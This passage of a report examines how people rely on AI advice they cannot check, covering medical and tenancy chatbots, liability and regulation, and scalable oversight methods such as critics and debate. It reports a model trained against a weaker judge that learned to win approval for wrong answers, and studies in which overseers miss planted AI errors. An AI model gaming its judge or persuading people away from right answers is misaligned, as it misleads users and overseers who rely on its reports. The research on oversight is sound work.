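People could still protect themselves if experience taught them which chatbots to distrust. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). In their third experiment, 420 psychology students answered 30 hard questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then received AI advice on five of them. For each student, the AI's first four answers were either all right or all wrong. For the fifth, the researchers chose a question that the student had answered correctly and with high confidence (95% on average), and the AI always argued for a wrong answer.

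The table excludes students who saw only a one-line hint. For those who had a conversation with the AI, it gives the share who gave up their right answer for the AI's wrong one.

| | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answer after each question | 67% | 21% |
| Students never learned the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

Students who received feedback learned to distrust the bad adviser, while those who didn't followed it at least as often as the good one (the ten-point difference was not statistically significant). In an earlier experiment without feedback, about nine in ten students adopted the AI's answer to a last question they felt unsure about, whatever the AI's record. They did so even though they rated the always-wrong AI as wrong more often than the always-right one.

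Feedback also had a drawback. Two-thirds of the students who had seen the AI be right four times let it talk them out of a correct answer they had been almost certain of. An AI that is nearly always right builds up the same kind of record with its users, which makes its rare mistakes more persuasive.

The researchers told the AI to persuade and barred students from looking anything up, so the percentages are probably higher than an ordinary chatbot would produce. The finding that feedback matters is more likely than the percentages to apply to everyday advice, where feedback is often late or missing, as with tax advice.

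### The Oxford trial

A layperson has to ask the question as well as judge the answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a trial that studied both steps with 1,298 people in Britain. Participants read medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They named the conditions they had considered and chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

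Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all of which are now old. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

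The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the chatbot users, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

Part of the loss came from what participants told the models. In these conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and 16 began with a message that left out important information, which a doctor would have asked for. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study in which doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients.

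The rest of the loss came after the chatbot had answered. Participants named a relevant condition only about half as often as the chatbots had mentioned one. On average, 34.0% of the conditions the chatbots mentioned were correct, compared with 38.7% of those the participants listed. Participants therefore did less than five percentage points better than if they had picked from the chatbots' suggestions at random.

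Sometimes participants had no way to judge the chatbot's advice. For example, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Newer chatbots may ask better questions, but they don't necessarily give more accurate advice. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, tested 22 ChatGPT models on whether 45 written cases needed emergency care, ordinary care or self-care. The best model was right 74% of the time, and newer models were no better overall. Those models also predate the current generation, and a trial like Oxford's with today's chatbots would be more informative than either result.

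### Services whose quality the buyer cannot judge

People relied on advice they could not check long before AI. Shoppers can judge the colour of a shirt before buying it and a restaurant meal after eating it. With other goods, they may be unable to judge the quality even afterwards. The economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni named these "credence goods" in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). One of their examples is the removal of an appendix. The patient recovers in the same way whether or not the appendix was diseased, and so never learns whether the operation was necessary.

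Much legal, medical and tax advice is a credence good, meaning that buyers cannot easily judge its quality even after using it. The mother who files as single and overpays by $975 may never find out. A photo-renaming program is not a credence good, because the user can see the result. Darby and Karni were mainly concerned with fraud by sellers who both diagnose a fault and charge for repairing it. A chatbot usually sells no repair, so the motive for fraud is weaker, but an honest mistake is just as hard for the buyer to detect.

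Buyers of credence goods rely on substitutes for their own check, such as licensing. An authority tests doctors and lawyers before they see their first client and can later stop them from practising, so the client needs to check only that the adviser has a licence. People who take advice from a chatbot can't rely on this substitute, because no chatbot is licensed.

Liability makes an adviser pay for bad advice after giving it, and it applies in part to AI. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) discusses *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case in which the airline's chatbot had misled a customer. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible, even though another page of its website had the correct information. In effect, the customer did not have to check one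 part of the website against another.

That case was unusually easy to prove because the customer found out about the error when the airline refused to pay, and the airline had given wrong information about its own rules. A tenant who moves out too early on a general-purpose chatbot's advice may never discover the mistake, and any lawsuit would be against a company that had told them to double-check.

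Reputation depends on customers finding out about bad advice and telling others. The experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that people learn little about an adviser's accuracy unless somebody shows them the right answers. Independent testers such as Which? can supply that information to everyone at once, but their tests cover few questions, and companies replace their models every few months.

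### The case for release and the case against

For some people, the alternative to a chatbot is no advice at all. In a March 2026 poll by the health research organisation KFF, 19% of Americans who used AI for health information said a major reason was that they couldn't afford a provider, and 18% said a major reason was that they didn't have a regular one. According to PBS, younger and poorer people were more likely to give such reasons. An adviser that is wrong one time in five may still be far better than none, and a warning to consult a professional is little use to someone who can't afford one.

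But most users have an alternative. Gallup found that 59% of recent users had used AI for research before seeing a doctor and 56% after a visit, while 14% had used it because they could not pay for a visit. If a chatbot replaces a visit to the doctor, its advice should be compared with the doctor's. The Oxford trial shows that a search engine can be a serious alternative too.

The argument against release is that the errors affect the people least able to notice them. Laypeople followed wrong diagnoses of skin photographs, and people without a lawyer must follow the same court rules as professionals. Blanchard and colleagues cite research in which people who knew less about AI were more receptive to it, partly because it seemed magical. KFF found that most people who use AI for health information are confident they can tell true from false, which gives them little reason to seek a second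 opinion. Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media* reports that about 42% of those who had used AI for physical health advice never followed up with a professional. Some of them will have received good advice and not needed a doctor, but the poll can't show how many.

### A worked example

Which argument is stronger depends on what people would otherwise do and on how much an error costs. Suppose that right advice about a dispute with a landlord is worth £300 to a tenant, and that the AI is right 80% of the time. A tenant who follows every answer can expect to gain

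0.8 × £300 − 0.2 × (cost of an error)

The table adds the two checkers from the beginning of the report. The layperson catches 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, while the lawyer catches 90% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones. Anyone who rejects an answer does nothing, and the table leaves out the time spent checking. All the figures are invented.

| | An error costs £200 | An error costs £2,000 |
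|---|---|---|
| No advice | £0 | £0 |
| AI, no check | £200 | −£160 |
| AI, checked by a layperson | £188 | −£64 |
| AI, checked by a lawyer | £224 | £188 |
| Free advice centre, right 95% of the time | £275 | £185 |

When errors are cheap, the AI is much better than no advice, and the layperson would do slightly better not to check it, because the check rejects too many right answers. When errors are expensive, the layperson loses money by using the AI, with or without a check, while the lawyer gains £188 from it. Without a check, the AI is better than no advice only if an error costs less than £1,200. That limit rises to about £1,540 with the layperson's check and £11,400 with the lawyer's.

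What tenants would do without the AI matters just as much. Suppose errors cost £200 and the AI draws some tenants away from the free advice centre. Each of them loses £75, while each tenant who would have had no advice gains £200. The AI then does more good than harm only if more than about 27% of its users would otherwise have had no advice. Even then, each tenant drawn away from the advice centre is still £75 worse off.

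### Warnings and referrals

A general warning is the easiest remedy to provide and one of the weakest. Blanchard and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which the message "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another experiment, with 400 people, a permanent disclaimer and two other measures reduced reliance on wrong answers in some conditions, but generally did not help people tell good advice from bad.

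Telling people where a system tends to fail seems more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study of three kinds of task in which descriptions of an AI's typical failures helped people detect its errors. In the housing example, a note that the chatbot often confuses the tenancy rules from before and after May 2026 would point the tenant towards the mistake. But an expert has to find such patterns and keep the notes up to date.

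Kelley and colleagues found that people disliked vague statements that AI makes mistakes and preferred direct advice to verify the results, though some wanted to know how. People who like this advice may still not follow it, or may not keep following it. Rowe, in *"Always verify AI" trains students to trust it more, not less*, argues that as models improve, students who check nearly always find nothing wrong, so they lose the habit and trust the AI more. Rowe would rather teach them which claims they can check and which they can only take on trust. Rowe doesn't test this experimentally, but I find the argument persuasive because a layperson who finds no error can't tell whether they missed one.

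Referring users to a professional passes the check to someone who can do it, but this works only if the chatbot refers the right cases. If a chatbot ends every answer with "see a doctor", users can't tell from the answer whether they need one. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical chatbots for patients, describes how too little urgency delays necessary care and too much sends people to appointments they don't need. It also criticises answers that mix self-care tips, emergency warnings and follow-up questions, since the user still has to work out which part applies.

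### Refusing to answer

A chatbot that can identify some of its own doubtful answers can withhold them. Suppose that in the worked example it declines 20 questions in every 100, and would have been wrong about half of them. It then gives 70 right answers and 10 wrong ones. If an error costs £2,000, the expected result for a tenant who doesn't check rises from a loss of £160 to a gain of £10. The gain would be about £47 if the people whose questions were declined reached the free advice centre and did as well there as everyone else. Withholding doubtful answers helps more than the layperson's check did, and requires no skill from the user.

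If an error costs only £200, the same refusals reduce the gain from £200 to £190. Refusing therefore helps most where errors are expensive, which is also the argument for limiting the topics a chatbot can advise on. A company could let its chatbot explain to tenants how to ask for a repair but not tell them when to move out. But an error on a question that seems ordinary can also be expensive, and a layperson may not mention the fact that makes it so.

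### Making the supplier pay

A supplier can correct an error once for all its users, whereas each user has to check separately. This is a good reason to make the supplier pay for errors. But a supplier that pays for all the harm and receives little of the benefit may withdraw too much advice. If one answer in five is wrong and each error costs £200, full compensation would average £40 per answer. A company that charges pennies for an answer would stop giving them, although its users gain £200 each.

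Regulators can also act against false promises without waiting for a user to discover an error. Blanchard and colleagues describe the US Federal Trade Commission's case against DoNotPay, which had marketed its chatbot as equivalent to a human lawyer without evidence. The final order, in January 2025, included a $193,000 penalty. Such cases discourage companies from overselling, but they don't prevent the same bad advice from a chatbot advertised with modest claims.

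### The American rule on software for clinicians

American medical law already distinguishes between users who can check advice and users who can't. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally regulates software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment as a medical device, but Congress exempted some software for health professionals. According to FDA (2026) guidance, exempt software must be intended to let professionals "independently review the basis" for its recommendations rather than rely primarily on them. It must also meet three other conditions, one of which excludes software that analyses medical images. An AI that diagnoses skin photographs would therefore be a device however well it explained its diagnoses.

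The guidance, dated 6 January 2026, relaxes the FDA's earlier approach. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the FDA will not enforce the device rules against some software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. Software for patients and caregivers generally still counts as a device, according to the training organisation CITI Program.

The distinction fits the evidence that specialists catch more errors, but it depends on whether a doctor could review the basis for the advice, not on how many errors doctors find. The dermatology physicians who used CORA could read every passage it cited but still missed many of its errors.

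The rule also has a gap for patients. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* stresses that a product's regulatory risk still depends on its intended use and marketing. A company that sells a general assistant and doesn't promote it for diagnosis may therefore stay outside the device rules, even if millions of patients ask the assistant for a diagnosis.

### Limits on unlicensed advice

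Some American states have begun to restrict chatbots that take the place of licensed professionals. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI therapy, though licensed therapists may still use AI for administrative and supporting work. Since January 2026 California has prohibited AI products from implying that their health advice comes from a licensed professional. The California law removes a false reason to trust the advice but still allows the advice itself, so users can still get a wrong answer from a chatbot that isn't presented as a doctor.

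The limits on giving legal advice depend on the country. American states generally restrict the practice of law to licensed lawyers, but how far this applies to chatbots is unsettled. In England, the Legal Services Act 2007 reserves certain work, such as conducting litigation, for authorised people and leaves most general legal advice open to anyone. A company there therefore needs no lawyer's licence to offer a chatbot that tells a tenant how much notice a landlord must give.

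## Human oversight when the AI knows more than its supervisor

AI companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and many employers ask staff to approve an AI system's output before anyone acts on it. As the systems improve, more of these supervisors have to judge work they could not have done themselves. Like a patient listening to a doctor, they can ask questions and notice contradictions, but they have no answer of their own to compare with the one they are given.

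*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer to the judge in "consultancy", an experimental set-up in which a single AI argues for an answer and a less knowledgeable judge questions it. A tenant who asks a chatbot about notice periods would be the judge in this comparison.

A supervisor's mistakes can spread further than a tenant's, because someone who approves wrong answers during training teaches the model to produce more of them. In 2024 Wen and colleagues found that training on human approval made a model's answers more convincing but no more accurate. The people judging the answers had only a few minutes for each one. After the training, the share of wrong answers they caught fell by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 points on programming problems.

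More time does not always make up for a lack of expertise. GPQA, published in 2023, is a set of difficult science questions with four possible answers each, so guessing would get 25% right. People who had or were studying for a doctorate in the field got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, although they could search the web and spent an average of more than half an hour on each question.

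Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI on tasks they could not judge unaided. Two of them, AI critics and debate, are designed to replace one hard judgement with smaller ones that the supervisor can make. Sandwiching is a way to test whether such methods work.

### Sandwiching

In a sandwiching experiment, researchers choose a task on which the model knows more than the participants but less than available experts. The participants use the model to reach an answer, by questioning it or asking it to split the problem into parts. The experts take part only at the end, when they score the answers. A method of using the model works well if it brings the participants' answers close to the experts' standard.

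In the housing example, tenants would question a chatbot and decide how much notice the landlord must give, and housing lawyers would mark their decisions. One tenant might ask which law is now in force, which grounds it recognises and whether any of them depends on when the tenancy began. The answer to each of these questions is easier to look up than the answer to "Is two months right?"

Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues tried it in 2022. Participants who chatted with an unreliable model did better than either the model alone or participants without it. This early result was encouraging, but sandwiching needs experts who can mark the answers. If a model knows more than every available expert, researchers can only test an oversight method on easier problems and hope that it also works on harder ones.

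### AI critics

A critic is a model that looks for faults in another model's answer. The supervisor then checks each alleged fault instead of searching the whole answer. For example, a critic might flag that the "two months" in the tenant's answer comes from section 21, which no longer applies. The tenant probably wouldn't have suspected this, but can look it up in a minute. Critics could be particularly useful for finding omissions, because they can give a layperson something to search for.

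In 2024, OpenAI tested AI critics that look for bugs in AI-written code. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that such critiques helped people find flaws in code and summaries, but that critics also reported problems that did not exist. A programmer can dismiss a false report by running the code, but a layperson may be unable to rule it out, which leaves them with two AI claims to check instead of one.

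Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps an AI judge assess a stronger model's answers to programming and logic puzzles. The critic improved the verdicts in three of five pairings of models, mainly because the judges accepted fewer wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without testing them. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement.

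If people behave similarly, a critic will not help a layperson much if they cannot check its criticisms. For example, "This answer is legally unsound" is much less useful to them than "Look up whether section 21 still applies," which they can check.

Critics can also learn to mislead the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems, rewarding it when a weaker model, acting as judge, approved its answers. Without a critic, the model learned to win approval for wrong answers, and its accuracy fell as training went on. With a critic, accuracy peaked at about 75% instead of 73% and then held up. But in early trials the critic won almost every time by writing at length, because the judge favoured long arguments. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which left less room for good explanations.

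### Debate before a less informed judge

In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge picks one. Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018, reasoning that a lie is easier to expose than to defend when the opponent is equally capable. The judge only has to decide the points the two sides dispute.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the work this kind of oversight takes by how much of the transcript the judge has to inspect. It proves that, in its mathematical model, a judge can settle even complex questions by inspecting very little of it. This reduces the work for a layperson only if they can judge the few steps that remain. A tenant, for example, may be able to tell whether a date falls before 1 May 2026, but not whether a clause makes someone a lodger.

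Early experiments gave mixed results. Michael and colleagues (2023) asked people questions about a story that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. The debaters could quote the story, so part of the gain may have come from giving judges evidence they lacked. Later experiments with AI judges found smaller and less consistent gains when the judge could see everything the debaters saw.

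In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested non-experts on ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

The debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy version, with one AI adviser, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). The adviser argued for the false statement half the time, so this version is a much harsher test than using an ordinary chatbot, which is usually right.

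Doubt alone could account for about nine of the 16 points gained from debate, because a judge who abandoned their first opinion and tossed a coin would be right half of the time. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, and in a group that small, 57.6% accuracy is not reliably better than guessing.

Combining several judges' verdicts helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and gave confident ones more weight, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other added nothing. AI judges without planted beliefs were right more often than the human judges but did not reliably benefit from debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

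### When help removes people's own corrections

People can catch an AI's errors only if they don't make the same ones. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured how often people share an AI's errors on tasks that resemble AI oversight, such as spotting deception or judging whether a robot's plan is dangerous. They collected 35,613 judgements on 3,957 questions from 416 online raters who were not specialists in the subjects, and took the most common answer of three raters as the human verdict.

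Without help, the raters were right on 62.5% of the questions and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3%. They often failed on different questions. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%.

In one form of assistance, raters saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short justification. The answers appeared in random order, so raters couldn't tell which one the model ranked highest. The middle row of the table can be derived from the paper's other figures.

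| Raters' accuracy | No assistance | Suggested answers |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Questions Sonnet got right | 76% | 84% |
| Questions Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |

Out of 1,000 questions, Sonnet would get 347 wrong. Raters would answer 127 of those correctly without suggestions, but only 71 with them. On the questions Sonnet got right, suggestions would give raters 48 more correct answers, so their overall score would hardly change. As with the physicians who used CORA, the average score doesn't show the lost corrections.

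Offering alternatives did not solve the problem. When the model's preferred answer was wrong but another answer on the list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on questions about deception and 16% on questions about which of two replies a person had preferred.

A second method split each question into parts and asked raters to fill in the ones the AI was unsure of. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on the questions that Google's Gemini model got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On one set of questions, the AI had already filled in 96% of the parts, so the raters mostly reviewed its work.

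These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues recruited the groups in separate studies and cannot show that they assigned people at random, so the raters may have differed between groups. The table also classifies questions by Sonnet's answers in a separate test. On two of the eight datasets, Sonnet could search the web in that test but not when it was helping raters, so some of the lost accuracy may come from poor suggestions on those datasets. The pattern still agrees with the randomised experiments in medicine, where wrong advice led people to abandon right answers.

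### Experts who let errors stand

Expert supervisors may fail to correct even an obvious error. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10. A list stated which of the five answers were right, so teachers could easily see that the work deserved either 8 or 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the mark came from a colleague or an AI, and asked what mark they would give.

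When the 5 was too harsh, the teachers' marks were on average 1.4 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given the 5, and 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label widened the gap by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the 5 was too lenient, the gap was 1.9 points with the colleague label and 1.8 with the AI label, but the difference was not significant.

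The size of all four gaps matters more than the label. Teachers had the evidence in front of them but still left marks well over a point from the fair one, whoever had supposedly made the mistake. Finding the error took almost no skill, so training in the subject would probably not have helped much. The harsh AI mark misled younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers most, but Goulas and colleagues urge caution about these differences.

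Experts caught 44% of the planted errors in the *EduPanel* study, where the errors were harder to see. Twelve experts with teaching experience rated 12 teaching videos on their own, then saw an AI's ratings and reasons. The researchers had changed some of the AI's ratings by at least two points on a five-point scale. Experts flagged 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. The researchers had told them that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had tampered with its ratings.

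The experts seldom revised their own ratings afterwards. They changed 21% of them when the AI's rating contained a planted error and 17% when it was right. Keeping one's own rating is usually the right response to a planted error, and only 17% of the revisions made in those cases moved towards the false score. The same reluctance to revise made the AI less useful when it was right. An expert can therefore fail to recognise an error without being misled by it, if they already have their own answer and keep to it.

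### Matching checkers to tasks

The evidence supports choosing checkers who know the subject, though job titles are a poor guide to who does. All 12 experts in the *EduPanel* study knew about teaching, but they initially missed a biology mistake that the AI found in a video, which placed the copying of DNA in the wrong stage of cell division. Judging it required a biologist's knowledge, which one expert said they lacked.

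In a rare direct comparison of skill levels, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026, *Looks Fine to Me*) gave 36 people programming tasks and an AI agent that wrote the code. In some tasks the code passed the supplied tests but broke a written requirement. Beginners fixed 16.7% of these hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part, so the exact rates are uncertain. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

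People's confidence was a poor indicator of how well they had checked. In 79% of the tasks where they missed the hidden fault, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better indicator. People averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Finding a fault creates extra work, though, so the difference doesn't prove that slower checking finds more faults.

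Some tasks may have no suitable checker available. In Shi and colleagues' data, people corrected the AI relatively often on questions about deception, but when people and the AI disagreed on questions about bias and fairness, the AI was more often right. An employer could use such results to decide where a human check is worth paying for, but would need to repeat the test whenever the model changed.

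### Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's

A supervisor who answers before seeing the AI's answer can compare the two. The *EduPanel* experts answered first, and planted errors rarely changed their minds, but the study had no group that saw the AI's ratings first. The evidence from diagnosis is also inconclusive about whether showing the AI's advice first does harm. The psychology students described earlier gave up answers they had been 95% sure of, so recording a judgement first does not protect people from a persuasive AI.

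Following the rule also takes a lot of work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which people oversaw an AI that graded tests. Most participants graded the tests by hand and compared their results with the AI's. One complained that "you still had to read everything".

An employer could ask supervisors for independent judgements on a random sample of cases and on the most serious ones. It could also show them the evidence but withhold the AI's verdict. Shi and colleagues cite a fact-checking study in which people relied on the AI more appropriately when they saw its search results without its conclusion. Neither approach helps a supervisor who cannot form a judgement.

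### Planting known errors

An organisation normally doesn't know its supervisors' hit rates, because nobody counts the errors they miss. It can measure a supervisor's hit rate by slipping answers it knows to be wrong into the normal work and counting how many the supervisor rejects. It then removes any the supervisor accepted before anyone acts on them. To measure the false-alarm rate, it also needs to include answers it knows to be right.

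If a checker has a hit rate h and sees n planted errors, the measured rate will usually fall within this distance of the true one:

1.96 × √(h(1 − h) / n)

If a checker catches 44% of 26 errors, the 95% margin of error on that rate is about 19 percentage points either way, which is too imprecise to compare two employees. With 100 errors, the margin is about 10 points. At 15 minutes per check, testing a checker on 100 planted errors takes 25 hours. If only 1% of the AI's answers are wrong, finding 100 natural errors would take about 10,000 checks, or 2,500 hours, and somebody would still have to establish which answers were wrong.

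Tests with planted errors can overstate how well people catch real ones. *EduPanel* used only errors that people could verify from the video without outside knowledge. Real errors include omissions and misunderstandings that nobody thought to plant. Planting many errors also makes them more common, and people tend to miss a smaller share of errors when errors are common, as in the blood-cell experiments.

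Regularly planting errors might also keep people alert. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had ended in a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came between the failure and the hidden fault. After seeing how their earlier solutions had done, they fixed 51% of the hidden faults in the second half of the study, up from 28% in the first, though practice may explain part of that improvement.

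Feedback on missed errors may be more useful than a general warning. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of people who had been warned later said they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of the others, but these self-reports don't measure how many errors they caught. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers behind the teacher experiment, argues in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to fail. Giving them a list of the planted errors they missed would show them this.

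### Sending scarce experts to the costliest errors

An expert who cannot check everything should go where a minute of checking prevents the most harm. If a surviving error costs c, and the expert can repair every error they find, a minute of checking saves on average

e × h × c / t

where e is the error rate, h the expert's hit rate and t the minutes per check. The figures below are invented, for a lawyer who checks a chatbot's answers to tenants.

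| | Asking for a repair | Responding to an eviction notice |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 20% | 10% |
| Hit rate | 90% | 90% |
| Time per check | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Cost of a surviving error | £50 | £2,000 |
| Checking time per caught error | 28 minutes | 167 minutes |
| Saving per minute of checking | £1.80 | £12 |

A lawyer would catch the most errors by checking the answers about repairs, but would save tenants the most money by checking those about eviction, even though each eviction error takes six times as long to catch.

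Research on dividing cases between people and AI has mostly tried to predict which of them will be right, and this has proved difficult. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of datasets, models and confidence measures. Even with the best-performing rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points lower than using the human or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate. The AI's confidence only moderately predicted its errors. Sorting cases by how much harm an error would do avoids this problem, because nobody has to know where the AI is wrong. It can still miss serious cases that look routine.

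Experts may also do better without the AI on the cases assigned to them. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as if they were independent of their own information. The researchers conclude that unless training can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone than to a radiologist assisted by the AI.

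Non-experts can refer the cases they are unsure about to an expert. In Carro and colleagues' debate experiments, judges were right 61.3% of the time overall and 75.0% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. But only 27.6% of verdicts reached that level, so an expert would have had to judge the other 72%, and a quarter of the confident verdicts would still have been wrong.

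### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, override or ignore the output, and stop the system. Article 26 will require organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

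These duties do not apply yet because EU lawmakers have postponed the high-risk rules, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the law, which include grading students and screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

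Article 14 describes what overseers must be able to do, but does not set a minimum share of errors they must catch. The Greek teachers could read the evidence and change the mark, yet many left it too close to 5. A provider could meet the article's design requirements with a clear display, an override button and a warning about automation bias, without knowing whether overseers catch 20% of errors or 80%.

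Technical standards could fill this gap by specifying how providers should test oversight, for example with planted errors. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards meant to support the law, which covers quality management. The others were still in development.

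## When advice that must be checked is worth having

Whether AI saves someone time depends on how long the check takes compared with doing the task by hand. Suppose getting an answer takes M minutes, checking it takes R, and doing the task without AI takes H. If the person accepts the answer with probability w and otherwise does the whole task by hand, the expected time is

M + R + (1 − w)H

AI therefore saves time only if

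M + R < wH

In other words, asking and checking must take less time than the work that the accepted answers save.

In an invented example, a task takes two hours by hand (H = 120). The AI answers in five minutes, and people accept 70% of its answers. Doing the task by hand when they reject an answer adds an average of 36 minutes per task. A specialist who checks an answer in 20 minutes therefore needs an average of 5 + 20 + 36 = 61 minutes per task, about half the usual time. A generalist who takes 80 minutes to check needs 121, one minute more than without AI.

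A faster AI would hardly help this generalist, because even if it answered instantly, the expected time would still be 116 minutes. Better answers would help more, because the expected time would fall to 97 minutes if the generalist could accept 90% of them.

### OpenAI's estimate

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) use the same formula in *GDPval*. GDPval is OpenAI's test of how well AI does professional work, such as preparing a report or a spreadsheet, in 44 occupations. On the 220 tasks they analysed, professionals needed an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 to review a model's version. For w, Patwardhan and colleagues used the share of cases in which experts preferred the model's work to a professional's.

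They also considered a professional who asks again after each failure. If every attempt has the same chance of success, the expected time with unlimited attempts is (M + R)/w. This is less than H under the same condition as before, so asking repeatedly saves time on average only if asking once does. The minutes in this table follow from the paper's averages.

| Model | Win rate | One attempt, then by hand | Repeated attempts |
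|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 404 minutes | 404 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 464 minutes | 882 minutes |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 398 minutes | 382 minutes |
| o3 | 35.2% | 373 minutes | 317 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 360 minutes | 291 minutes |

GPT-5 produced its work about 90 times as fast as a professional. A professional who reviewed that work and redid the failures would finish only 1.12 times as fast as without AI. If the review takes 109 minutes, a model has to win about 28% of the time for the professional to save any time.

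The last column is probably too optimistic in one respect. A model that fails a task once may have failed because the task is hard for it, and so may fail again. Patwardhan and colleagues think their formula is too pessimistic, since professionals can improve their instructions after a failure and get quicker at reviewing.

The win rate is also a strict standard, because work can be good enough without being better than a professional's. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses, they rated only about 29% as bad or catastrophic. If professionals redid only those, the average time with GPT-5 would be about 185 minutes instead of 360.

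These models are more than a year old, so the win rates are out of date. The review times came from experts in each occupation, and GDPval has no figures for anyone else. At GPT-5's win rate, a reviewer who needed more than about 153 minutes would have lost time.

### Adding the errors that survive

The break-even rule is seriously flawed because it rewards people for not checking. Someone who accepts every answer unread has R = 0 and w = 1, and finishes in M minutes. Poor checkers, like the layperson in the table at the beginning of the report, can also seem to benefit more from AI because they reject less of its advice.

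Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which made up about 3% of the GPT-5 losses that experts rated. A fairer comparison adds the expected loss from errors on both sides, because people also make mistakes without AI. Let L be the time lost to an error that someone acts on, and u the person's own error rate. As before, e is the AI's error rate and h the checker's hit rate. AI is then worth using if

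M + R + L × e(1 − h) < w(H + L × u)

The new term on the left is the loss from AI errors that the person misses when checking. The new term on the right is the loss from the person's own errors, which they avoid whenever they accept the AI's answer.

Suppose an error wastes ten hours (L = 600). Of all the AI's answers, 2% are wrong and get past the specialist, and 12% are wrong and get past the generalist. Working by hand, the specialist makes an error in 3% of tasks and the generalist in 10%.

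| | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
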